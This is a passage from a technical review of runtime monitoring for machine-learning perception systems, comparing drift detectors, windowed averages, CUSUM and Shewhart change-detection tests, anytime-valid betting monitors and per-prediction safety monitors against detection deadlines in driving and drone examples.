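A common rule raises an alert when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.2, regardless of sample size. With ten equally filled bins and a large reference sample, the average PSI for a window of n predictions is about 9/n even without drift. For a window of 50, that is 0.18, which is close to the alert threshold.

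Neither of these methods detects a change in how two features relate to each other if each feature keeps its own distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can, because it compares whole lists of numbers, such as the features a neural network extracts from an image. It uses a kernel function to score how similar two lists are. MMD squared is the average similarity within the window, plus the average within the reference, minus twice the average between them. If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the monitor can shuffle the items between the two groups many times and recompute MMD squared after each shuffle.

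SafeML combines several distance measures of this kind into a safety monitor. As *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes, it stores the distribution of every feature for every class during training. In operation, it fills a buffer with inputs, sorts them by the class the model assigned, and measures how far each distribution has moved from the stored one. A bootstrap test estimates how often random resampling would produce a distance at least as large. Sorting by class makes rare classes slow to check. If one prediction in ten is a pedestrian, collecting 100 pedestrian predictions takes 1,000 predictions in total. Pedestrians the model misses are never included in the pedestrian sample.

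Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, used SafeML without waiting for a buffer of images. In their simulation, a convoy of automated vehicles reads speed-limit signs. The monitor compares each image's colour values with those of the training images using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the test gives a p-value of 0.01 or less in any of the three colour channels, the monitor marks the image as unreliable, and the vehicles can fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

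This removes the wait but requires testing every image. If the p-values are accurate, three tests at the 1 per cent level can reject up to 3 per cent of ordinary images. At ten images a second, that could mean a false alarm about every three seconds. An image with ordinary colours passes the tests even if the model misreads the sign.

### Why a window hides a single error

Suppose a monitor averages a score over the last n predictions. In normal operation, the scores vary independently around a known mean with standard deviation σ. One faulty prediction then produces a score that deviates from the mean by δ. It moves the average by δ/n, while chance alone moves the average by about σ/√n, its standard error. The z-score, which is the deviation measured in standard errors, is

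z = (δ/n)/(σ/√n) = δ/(σ√n).

A score five standard deviations from the mean would be very unusual by itself. Among 100 predictions, it gives z = 0.5, which is well within ordinary variation. If the monitor alerts at z = 3, the faulty score would have to be 30 standard deviations from the mean to trigger it.

The KS test is even less sensitive to a single error. One score out of 100, however extreme, can change D by at most 0.01, so if the scores otherwise match the reference, at least 14 have to change for D to reach 0.136. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no score, so the miss may not change D at all.

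Persistent errors add up. With k faulty predictions in the window, each shifted by δ, the z-score becomes kδ/(σ√n), and an alert at threshold z requires

k = zσ√n/δ.

For a shift of one standard deviation, a window of 100 and a threshold of 3, k is 30. At ten frames a second, 30 predictions take about 3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 40 metres. The deadline in the driving example was 1.4 seconds, so this monitor would raise the alert too late, at about the moment of impact.

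Thirty is also optimistic. With 30 faulty frames the expected z-score is exactly 3, but chance moves the average down as often as up, so the monitor has only an even chance of raising an alert. A 90 per cent chance takes 43 faulty frames. Neighbouring frames are also similar, so their scores are not independent. If the correlation between successive scores is 0.9 and fades steadily as frames get further apart, the average of 100 frames is only about as precise as the average of five independent ones. The monitor then needs a much higher threshold to keep the same rate of false alarms, and even 100 faulty frames with a one-sigma shift would not normally raise an alert.

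A shorter window reduces the delay but makes small shifts harder to detect. With nine frames, a one-sigma shift has an expected z-score of 3 once all nine are faulty, which takes just under a second. With fewer than nine, the expected z-score stays below 3 even when every frame is faulty. A one-frame window, which checks a single prediction, would detect the five-sigma error at once but miss the one-sigma shift almost every time. Methods such as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations as they arrive, do not require a fixed window.

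The delay also depends on how often the monitor runs its test. A window of 200 frames covers 20 seconds, in which the car travels 278 metres. If the monitor tests only when a window is full, the car can travel almost that far between the start of a fault and the next test. Testing after every frame avoids this wait, but the monitor then runs 200 times as many tests, each of which can raise a false alarm.

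### False alarms in thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated running drift detectors every day on the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 census records with 14 features each. In the first experiment, he drew a batch of records from the reference data on each of 30 days, so nothing had changed and every alert was false. Besides KS, PSI and MMD, he tested least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two distributions directly, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alert if it succeeds too often. The table gives the number of days with a false alarm, averaged over five runs.

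| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PSI was useless at small batch sizes, which is consistent with the calculation for 50 records. The differences between KS, LSDD and MMD are too small to rank them, because most amount to only one or two alerts. For example, an average of 0.2 days over five runs is a single false alarm in 150 days.

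Singh then added drift by raising the ages in the data by 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, phasing in each increase over ten days. The results below are for the smallest and largest shifts.

| Detector | Drift days with an alert, 5 years | Days to first alert | Drift days with an alert, 20 years | Days to first alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% | 7.4 | 90% | 2.0 |
| PSI | 40% | 5.2 | 84% | 2.6 |
| LSDD | 8% | 7.0 | 74% | 3.6 |
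| Adversarial validation | 0% | none | 46% | 6.4 |
| MMD | 0% | none | 0% | none |

If the ages rose evenly over the ten days, KS raised its first alert in each of the four shifts after they had risen by 3.3 to 4.2 years. The standard deviation of age in this data is about 13 years, so with 200 records a day, such a shift is roughly four standard errors of the average. Faster drift therefore led to an earlier alert mainly because it reached a detectable size sooner. MMD's low false-alarm rate was not much of an advantage, because with its default kernel it never detected a change in only one of the 14 features.

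Some of the findings are hard to interpret. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when a monitor runs several tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the numbers in his detailed results are identical with and without it at every batch size. He also gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as about 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. A single test at the 5 per cent level should produce 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the KS test produced far fewer, so its nominal level does not predict its false-alarm rate well here. The experiment covers one dataset and a change in one feature, and it does not measure whether the change made any model less accurate.

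False alarms would also be more frequent in a car than in a system that is checked daily. A team that runs one check a day can tolerate one false alarm in 150 checks. If a car tested a new window of 200 frames every 20 seconds, the same rate would produce a false alarm every 50 minutes, and PSI's rate at 200 records would produce one about every six minutes.

### Filling the window takes longer than testing it

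Window size and computing time both add to the delay in detecting drift in drone images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks to classify aerial scenes and then tested them on images from two other collections with matching classes. One network's accuracy fell from 98.21 to 84.37 per cent on the harder collection. They passed the new images to drift detectors in windows of 16, 32 and 64 and counted how often each detector reported a change.

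Detection generally improved with larger windows, but the methods differed widely. The Cramér–von Mises test is similar to KS but adds up the differences between two distributions instead of taking the largest. For the network above, it detected most shifted windows even with 16 images. A method based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far two distributions differ, detected few shifted windows of that size and needed more images. A detector's performance could also change with the network or collection, so no window size was sufficient in general.

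The software also affected computing time. One programming library ran the same KS test faster than another, and MMD and LSDD ran quickly because they used a graphics processor. Almansour and Tonguz deliberately left out the time needed to fill the window, which depends on how fast images arrive. At ten images a second, the three window sizes would take 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 seconds to fill. A car at 50 km/h would travel 22 metres while the smallest window filled and 89 metres while the largest did.

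They also tested methods that score each image by itself, which took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image. These methods avoided the wait but separated the new images from the old ones only moderately. When set to catch 95 per cent of the images it was meant to flag, even the best method had a false-positive rate of 83 per cent.

The results for whole windows are a favourable case because every image in a shifted window came from the new collection. When conditions change during a drive, the first window after the change usually contains some frames from before it, which reduce the window's difference from the reference. A short window can also differ from the reference for harmless reasons. For example, twenty seconds in a tunnel produce 200 similar dark frames that look nothing like an average drive, even if the detector finds every vehicle in them.

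### The first error and the thousands after it

A drift detector does not reliably protect against the first faulty prediction. It cannot catch errors made in familiar conditions, such as the image classifier's errors on its own training data, because no drift has occurred. When conditions do change, the model can make mistakes before the window has filled. In a car, such a mistake could be a failure to brake for a pedestrian, and detecting the drift afterwards would not prevent the harm. At the drone network's reduced accuracy of 84.37 per cent, the chance of at least one error among the first 16 images is 93 per cent if errors are independent. If errors cluster, that chance is lower, but the first error is more likely to persist.

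A detector of input drift can sometimes raise an alert before the model's outputs go wrong. For example, it might do so as daylight fades, while the model is still finding every pedestrian. Whether it does depends on how gradually the light fades and how much change the model can tolerate, and neither is known in advance.

Drift detection is useful because it limits how many errors follow the first. The drone network's error rate rose from 1.79 to 15.63 per cent. At the higher rate, it would make about 5,600 errors in an hour at ten images a second. It would make only about 10 if a detector with a window of 64 raised an alert as soon as the window filled and the drone then stopped relying on the network. The first of those errors could still cause an accident, but there would be far fewer errors in total over many flights. Similarly, a detector that takes a day to detect the effect of the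 car's dirty camera is no use in an emergency, but it can still prevent months of driving with worse detection.

This benefit depends on the alert coinciding with worse predictions and on the response removing the danger. In *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift*, Poenaru-Olaru (2026) studied drift detectors in systems that predict failures, detect anomalies and forecast demand in computer operations. She found them promising for monitoring, but whether an alert justified retraining a model depended on the dataset. For anomaly detection and forecasting, retraining after drift alerts sometimes produced lower accuracy than retraining on a fixed schedule.

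When the response depends on people, it can take days. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) asked 91 practitioners how long they took to identify and resolve problems in running systems. The most common answer, from 44 per cent, was one to two days. Another 16 per cent needed less than a day, 23 per cent three to five days, 4 per cent a week and 12 per cent longer. These are the respondents' own estimates. They include repair time and cover problems such as slow servers, so they don't measure detection latency. Most respondents worked on ordinary software services rather than vehicles. If engineers took two days to fix a drone's network, and the drone kept using it for an hour a day in the changed conditions, it would make about 11,000 errors in that time.

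## Sequential statistics and the price of fewer false alarms

Engineers who use a fixed window must choose its length before they know how large the change will be. Sequential tests avoid most of that choice by updating a running total after every prediction and raising an alert when the total reaches a threshold. Larger changes trigger an alert after fewer predictions. The theory also provides a formula for the shortest average delay any test can achieve at a given rate of false alarms.

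### A running total in place of a window

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the best-known sequential test in 1954 for inspecting factory output. His cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in its usual modern form needs two probability distributions for the monitor's score: f₀ while the predictions are sound, and f₁ after a fault. Each new score x_n gives a log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)), which is positive if the score is more likely under a fault and negative if it is less likely. CUSUM adds up these ratios but never lets the total fall below zero. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the recursion as

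W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln(f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n))),

starting from zero, and the alert comes at the first n for which W_n ≥ h.

Suppose sound predictions produce normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault raises the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio for a score x_n is then x_n − 0.5. Scores of 1.2, −0.3 and 2.1 would take the total from 0 to 0.7, back to 0, and up to 1.6. Before the fault, the ratio averages −0.5, and the floor at zero keeps the total from drifting down. After the fault, the ratio averages 0.5, so the total tends to rise. Without the floor, an hour of sound driving at ten predictions a second would leave the total at about −18,000, and a fault would then take about an hour to bring it back to zero.

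The exponentially weighted moving average is a simpler alternative. It computes Z_n = (1 − λ)Z_{n−1} + λx_n, so old scores lose weight gradually instead of dropping out of a window. With λ = 0.1, a single five-sigma score moves the average by 2.2 of its own standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for a plain average of 100 scores. Engineers still have to choose λ, with larger values suited to sudden large deviations and smaller values to slow small ones.

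All these tests eventually raise a false alarm. The average run length to a false alarm, written E_∞[T], is the expected number of predictions before an alert if no change ever occurs. At ten predictions a second, one false alarm every ten hours on average corresponds to a run length of 360,000 predictions. False alarms occur more or less at random, so the chance of one in the first hour is still about 10 per cent.

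### The shortest possible delay

The classical problem is to minimise the delay among all tests whose average run length is at least some value γ. The delay depends on when the change occurs and on the scores before it. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, Gary Lorden gave the first worst-case formulation in 1971. If the change comes at prediction ν and the alert at prediction T, his measure is the largest possible value, over every ν and every earlier sequence of scores, of

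E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | x₁, …, x_{ν−1}].

The superscript + replaces negative values with zero. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero just before the change. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder measure, the largest value over ν of E_ν[T − ν + 1 | T ≥ ν], which averages over all histories without an earlier false alarm.

Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves the smallest possible worst-case delay as γ grows large. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) reports that George Moustakides and Ya'acov Ritov later proved CUSUM exactly optimal under Lorden's measure for any γ above 1. The paper describes the exact optimum under Pollak's measure as still an open problem.

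For large γ, the smallest delay under either measure is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / KL, where KL = ∫ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx.

Here γ is the required average run length in predictions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the faulty scores from the sound ones. KL is also the average amount each prediction adds to the CUSUM total after the change. A threshold of h = ln γ guarantees the required run length, so the delay is ln γ divided by KL. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same expression as a lower bound for every test, so no algorithm using the same scores can do much better.

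For a normal score whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the KL divergence is δ²/2. At one false alarm every ten hours, ln γ is 12.8. A one-sigma shift has a KL divergence of 0.5 and takes about 26 predictions to detect, while a three-sigma shift has a KL divergence of 4.5 and takes about 3. The table gives the delay in predictions for other combinations.

| One false alarm per | γ | Half-sigma shift | One-sigma | Two-sigma | Three-sigma |
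|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 84 | 21 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 hours | 360,000 | 102 | 26 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 hours | 3.6 million | 121 | 30 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 hours | 36 million | 139 | 35 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only 2.3/KL predictions, which is about half a second for a one-sigma shift and a twentieth of a second for a three-sigma shift. The size of the shift affects the delay much more. Using a score that responds twice as strongly to faults cuts the delay to a quarter, whereas accepting ten times as many false alarms, starting from one in ten hours, cuts it by only 18 per cent.

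At 50 km/h, the car travels 36 metres during 26 predictions. With the pedestrian 40 metres away, the system had 1.4 seconds to detect the fault, or 14 predictions including the first faulty one. That is usually enough time to detect a three-sigma shift but not a one-sigma shift. CUSUM still improves on the 100-frame window with a threshold of 3, which needed about 30 predictions to detect a one-sigma shift and would raise several false alarms an hour even if the scores were independent.

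The formula gives only an approximate minimum. Under a finer approximation that accounts for the total overshooting the threshold, h = 12.8 is stricter than necessary for a one-sigma shift and would produce a false alarm only about every 64 hours. Lowering h to 10.9 would raise the false alarm rate to one every ten hours and reduce the average delay to about 22 predictions.

### Unknown faults and similar frames

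These results assume that engineers know both distributions and that the scores are independent. Scores from sound predictions are easy to collect, but f₁ describes faults that may not have happened yet. If engineers tune CUSUM to a one-sigma shift and the real shift is three sigma, each prediction adds 2.5 to the total on average, and the alert comes after about 5 predictions instead of 3. The opposite mistake causes a much longer delay. In a CUSUM tuned to a three-sigma shift, a real shift of one sigma lowers the total by 1.5 per prediction on average, so the alert comes only after a run of unusually high scores, which takes more than 20 seconds on average.

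Tajer and Heydari (2026) warn in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* that a test using distributions estimated from data generally loses its exact guarantees unless it also accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates.

Video frames violate the independence assumption. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, as in the earlier example with windows. A score that happens to be high will then stay high for several frames, and CUSUM counts each as new evidence. With h = 12.8 and CUSUM tuned for a one-sigma shift, a chance rise to about two sigma that fades over the next second can trigger an alert. By a rough calculation, the monitor would raise false alarms several times a minute.

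Engineers who know the correlation can subtract the part of each score that the previous one predicts, and apply CUSUM to the remainder. This restores the false alarm rate but also removes most of a small persistent shift. KL falls from 0.5 to about 0.026 per prediction, and the formula gives a delay of about 490 predictions, or 49 seconds. Sudden large shifts become easier to detect, because the previous score does not predict the jump. A three-sigma jump equals almost seven standard deviations of the remainder, enough for an alert on the first frame in most cases. Real scores may have a more complicated dependence. Tajer and Heydari note that their analysis does not apply to dependent observations without modification.

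### A deadline instead of an average

An average delay is also a poor guide to whether alerts come in time. With the lower threshold of 10.9, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay for a one-sigma shift, but it would raise an alert within the 14 available predictions for only about one fault in six. Moustakides (2014) observes in *Multiple Optimality Properties of the Shewhart Test* that the classical measures allow arbitrarily long delays.

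One way to discourage long delays is to penalize them more heavily. Moustakides describes a criterion by H. Vincent Poor in which a delay of k predictions carries a penalty of (1 − c^k)/(1 − c). The penalty grows disproportionately with the delay if c is above 1 and levels off if c is below 1. The optimal test is the same as CUSUM except that it multiplies each likelihood ratio by c. Neither version has a sharp cut-off like the deadline in the driving example.

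The alternative is to maximise the probability of an alert within the first m predictions after the change. In Pollak's form, the measure is the smallest value, over all possible change times ν, of

P_ν(ν ≤ T < ν + m | T ≥ ν),

again subject to E_∞[T] ≥ γ. This is the earlier probability P(T ≤ D) for a deadline of m predictions, with one difference in notation: T here is the number of the prediction that triggers the alert, not the latency.

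### Judging only the latest frame

Moustakides solved this problem for m = 1, when the alert must come on the first faulty prediction. The optimal method is the Shewhart test, a much older and simpler procedure that Walter Shewhart devised for factory control charts. It compares the likelihood ratio of the latest score with a constant threshold ν* and ignores all earlier scores. The false-alarm limit determines the threshold through

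P_∞(f₁(x)/f₀(x) ≥ ν*) = 1/γ.

The proof covers both Lorden's and Pollak's versions of the criterion and compares the Shewhart test with every other rule, including those that use the whole history of scores. If the scores are independent and only an immediate alert counts, earlier scores don't help detection.

If scores are normally distributed and the limit is one false alarm in ten hours, the test raises an alert when a score exceeds 4.54 standard deviations. It detects a fault that shifts one frame's score by five standard deviations about 68 per cent of the time, because chance variation can still keep the score below the threshold. It detects a one-frame shift of three standard deviations only about 6 per cent of the time. Because the test is optimal, no monitor that uses this score and meets the false-alarm limit can detect more of them. Detecting half of these smaller shifts would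 require a threshold of three standard deviations, which would produce a false alarm about every 74 seconds.

CUSUM is a poor choice for isolated errors if engineers have tuned it to small shifts. When its total is zero and h is 12.8, the version tuned to a one-sigma shift raises an alert on a single score only if that score is above 13. But CUSUM detects persistent errors faster than the Shewhart test does. It takes about 3 predictions on average to detect a persistent three-sigma shift, compared with about 16 for the Shewhart test. The Shewhart test catches only 59 per cent of such shifts within 14 predictions, and it would take about 5,000 predictions, or more than eight minutes, to detect a persistent one-sigma shift.

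Moustakides shows that for very large shifts, CUSUM reduces to the Shewhart test. This happens when the required run length is no more than 1/Φ(−δ/2), where δ is the shift in sigma and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a shift of 6.18 sigma, the tests are the same for run lengths up to 1,000 predictions, and the average delay is at most 1.001 predictions. By the same formula, a run length of 360,000 would need a shift of about 9.1 sigma.

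After an isolated error, the scores return to normal, unlike after the change in this theorem. In *Quickest Search for a Change Point*, Heydari and Tajer (2018) studied a sequence with several temporary changes at unknown times, where the aim is to stop exactly when one begins. They proved that the Shewhart test is optimal for this problem too.

### Deadlines of several frames

Tajer and Heydari extended the theory in 2026 to deadlines of more than one prediction. Their test adds up the evidence for every starting time that would still make an alert count as successful. For a deadline of two predictions, the change may have begun with the current score or the one before it, so if ℓ_t is the latest likelihood ratio, the statistic is

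ℓ_t + ℓ_t ℓ_{t−1}.

Longer deadlines add a product of three ratios, then four, and so on. The statistic excludes evidence from before the deadline window, since an alert for a fault that began then would already be too late. The threshold varies with the recent scores, because a high score now also strengthens the evidence at the next prediction and so makes it more worthwhile to wait.

In simulations with a one-sigma shift and a two-prediction deadline, the new test was only slightly better than the Shewhart test. With an average run length of about 100 predictions between false alarms, it caught the change in time in 19.2 per cent of cases for the least favourable starting time tried, compared with 17.6 per cent for the Shewhart test and 9.9 per cent for CUSUM. In the car, that run length would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds. When Tajer and Heydari allowed a false alarm about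 every 20 predictions, the three tests were almost equal, at between 43 and 46 per cent.

The difference was larger in another simulation, where no single score could give strong evidence. The change made the scores less variable without moving their mean, so no score's likelihood ratio could exceed 5. Starting from zero, a CUSUM total can then rise by at most 2 ln 5, or 3.2, in two predictions. If the false-alarm limit requires a threshold above that, CUSUM cannot meet the deadline for a change that begins while its total is zero.

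The proof of exact optimality applies to an average over possible starting times, each weighted by the probability that the test is still running then. For deadlines of two or more predictions, Tajer and Heydari prove only an upper bound on worst-case performance. This corrects their earlier conference paper, which claimed that the test was optimal in the worst case.

The variable threshold is also difficult to compute for long deadlines. For a deadline of m predictions, a direct calculation with M grid points for each past score needs about M^(m−1) grid points in total. This comes to 10^26 with 100 grid points per score and the 14-prediction deadline from the driving example. A constant threshold of γ avoids the calculation and still guarantees the average run length. In a simulation with a three-prediction deadline and a run length near 50, the constant threshold detected 83 per cent of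 changes in time, compared with 89 per cent for the variable one.

Tajer and Heydari prove that the constant threshold is close to optimal, and that its success rate approaches 100 per cent, as γ and the deadline grow, provided the deadline stays clearly longer than ln γ / KL. This condition gives a quick check for the driving example. Fourteen predictions with a one-sigma shift provide 14 × 0.5 = 7 units of evidence on average, but the false-alarm limit requires 12.8. A three-sigma shift provides 63. The average evidence reaches 12.8 at a shift of about 1.35 sigma, and below that most alerts are likely to come too late. However, the success rate changes only gradually around this point, and the theorem does not prove that detection must fail below it.

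### False-alarm guarantees that hold at any time

Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of a false alarm no matter how often the monitor checks, and they do not require engineers to know how scores will behave after a fault. Most of them track the model's error rate or another measure of its losses.

An ordinary statistical test guarantees its stated error rate only if it is checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tested a standard confidence bound with a 10 per cent error rate. The bound met that rate when checked once, but when it was recomputed as new data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10 per cent. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares monitors for systems in which one language model grades the output of others. A rolling z-test,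 which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of drift-free runs on one dataset and 67 per cent on another. An anytime-valid test, which keeps its error rate however often it is checked, did so in 3 per cent.

Many of these methods work like a series of bets against the claim that the model is sound. In the version of Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, the monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. If r is the highest acceptable error rate, z_i is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and s_i is the stake, the wealth after t predictions is

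M_t = (1 + s₁(z₁ − r)) × … × (1 + s_t(z_t − r)).

The monitor may choose each stake using only past results. With r = 0.05 and a constant stake of 2, a correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and a wrong one by 2.9. If exactly 5 per cent of predictions are wrong, the average factor is 1, so the bets make no profit on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A monitor that raises an alert at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it runs for years. This is a stronger guarantee than an average run length.

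Podkopaev and Ramdas reach a similar guarantee with confidence bounds. They estimate an upper bound on the model's error rate from labelled test data and update a lower bound on its error rate in operation. The monitor raises an alert when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, so it can ignore input changes that do little harm. In one test, they fed altered images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Only shifting and distorting the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points, although it looked like the mildest alteration.

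Conformal test martingales bet on how unusual each new example is. The monitor gives each one a p-value, roughly the share of reference examples that are at least as unusual. If new and reference data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) note that martingales that test for exchangeability also raise alerts for harmless changes. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a hospital whose patients become slightly younger. No alert is needed, because young adults are common in the training data and their risk is easy to predict.

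Prinster and colleagues therefore weight the reference examples to reflect a mild change in the inputs. If the weighted p-values still look wrong, the monitor raises an alert. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps show whether the inputs or their relation to the correct answers changed. The guarantee now depends on correct weights. The published theory also needed a correction because earlier versions omitted a key assumption, though Prinster and colleagues say this does not affect the experiments.

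Driving data fit poorly with the assumptions behind all three guarantees. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable even when nothing is wrong, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas assumes independent examples. Timans and colleagues don't assume independence, but they define a model as sound only if its expected error rate, given everything that has happened so far, stays below r at every step. A detector that has just missed a pedestrian is likely to miss her again in the next frame, so it violates this condition even if its overall error rate is acceptable.

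### What the guarantees leave open about delay

None of these false-alarm guarantees limits the time to detect a real fault. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats short detection time as a separate aim, and Timans and colleagues can bound it only under additional conditions. The delay also depends on how harmful the change is. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that, for one scheme, the expected delay varies inversely with the rise in the model's average loss. Farran's monitor, in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), detected changes about as often as the strongest competing methods on a standard benchmark, but took substantially longer when the drift was local.

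A long period of good performance can make the delay much longer. In the betting example, suppose the error rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. If the rise comes at the start, the wealth typically reaches the alert threshold of 20 after about 43 predictions. If it comes after 1,000 predictions at the 5 per cent rate, the constant stake has already lost almost all the wealth, and the alert takes about 710 predictions, or 71 seconds. A monitor can reduce its stake while the bets are losing, but it then needs time to raise the stake again after the fault.

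The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas has a similar problem when it allows for gradually changing data, because it then tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If the error rate rose from 5 to 15 per cent after 10,000 predictions, the average would take another 10,000 predictions, or about 17 minutes, to rise by five percentage points. A monitor with a tolerance of five points could not be expected to raise an alert before then.

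Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that resembles CUSUM's floor at zero. The monitor starts a new test at every prediction and raises an alert as soon as any test does. Losses in older tests no longer matter, but the guarantee weakens to an average of at least 1/α predictions before a false alarm. For the same limit of one false alarm in ten hours, the betting test would have to reach a wealth of 360,000. With a stake of 2, that would take about 180 predictions, or 18 seconds, after the error rate rose to 15 per cent.

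The betting rule can also set a minimum delay. Prinster and colleagues use a rule that multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5 per prediction, however unusual the example. Starting from 1, the wealth needs at least 8 predictions to reach 20 and at least 32 to reach 360,000. At ten predictions a second, 32 predictions take 3.2 seconds, more than twice the time available before the car must brake for the pedestrian.

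Like DDM, the tests that track the error rate need labels, and the delays above assume that labels arrive immediately. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive later or in batches. Their limit on false alarms still holds, but late labels delay the alert by at least as long as the labels themselves are delayed.

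## Checks on a single prediction

A per-prediction check accepts or rejects each output as soon as the model produces it, so it delays the alert only by its computing time. A check that uses a window or a running total takes longer because it needs several predictions.

### A discouraging benchmark from 2021

Early results with such checks were poor. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on a small image classifier with about 100,000 adjustable parameters. A reconstruction monitor redrew each image and measured how much the copy differed from the original. An activation monitor compared the activity of an inner layer with its range during training. A confidence monitor used an adjusted version of the classifier's own probability. Each monitor had to detect the unusual images in 79 datasets,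 which mixed ordinary images with ones that were snowy, foggy, noisy, corrupted or deliberately attacked, or that showed objects of unknown classes.

The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for random guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The same monitor's results also varied widely, with the reconstruction monitor scoring 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. When German traffic signs were the familiar images and Belgian signs the strange ones, the confidence monitor flagged 99 per cent of the German signs.

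On ordinary images, the monitors made the whole system worse. The test system cancelled a classification whenever a monitor raised an alert. On traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone but between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor attached.

The checks were not especially fast either. According to the table of timings, the confidence monitor took 25 milliseconds per image, the activation monitor 53 and the reconstruction monitor 222, on a laptop processor that needed at most 7 milliseconds for the classification. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 70 milliseconds for all but one configuration, which does not fit the last figure.) A monitor that takes 222 milliseconds per image cannot keep up with ten images a second.

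This benchmark is out of date. Its classifier was very small even by 2021 standards, and researchers have since built monitors specifically for object detectors. The benchmark's monitors were also meant to detect unusual images rather than wrong predictions, which is a questionable target.

### Unusual, uncertain or wrong

Guérin and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs misses many of a model's errors. They also found that which monitor ranked best depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or to find unfamiliar inputs. Of six monitors, one that stores ranges of neuron activity caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at finding unfamiliar images. A team that wants to catch errors could therefore pick the wrong monitor if it relies on a published ranking for unfamiliar inputs.

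Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Is the input unusual? This compares the input with the training data, and the model's answer does not matter.
- Is the model uncertain? This depends on how the model divides its probability among the possible answers, or on how much the answer would change if engineers trained the model again.
- Is the prediction wrong? This compares the answer with the truth, which is missing on the road.

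A model's confidence and the familiarity of a scene don't always show whether a prediction is correct. Suppose a pedestrian stands beside a row of bollards on a clear afternoon, and a car's classifier labels her "post" with a probability of 0.98. A good monitor would reject this prediction, even though the scene is ordinary and the model is confident. On another day, low sun makes the camera image far brighter than anything in the training data, but the classifier labels the pedestrian correctly with a probability of 0.97, and a good monitor would accept the prediction.

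The photographs Guérin and colleagues used include similar cases. Their classifier labelled an unaltered picture of a frog as a ship, but still recognised a cat in a picture brightened to four times its original level.

### Confidence scores

The check that needs the least computation compares the highest softmax probability with a threshold. The network has already computed this probability, so the check takes almost no time. It accepts both driving scenes above. This is correct for the sunlit pedestrian, but dangerous for the pedestrian labelled as a post.

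Softmax exaggerates differences because it uses exponentials. Suppose the classifier has only two classes and its raw outputs are 8 for "post" and 4 for "pedestrian". The ratio of their probabilities is then e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so "post" gets a probability of 0.98. Temperature scaling, which Cheng and colleagues used to soften their digit reader's probabilities, divides every raw output by a constant T before taking exponentials. With T = 3, the probability of "post" falls to 0.79.

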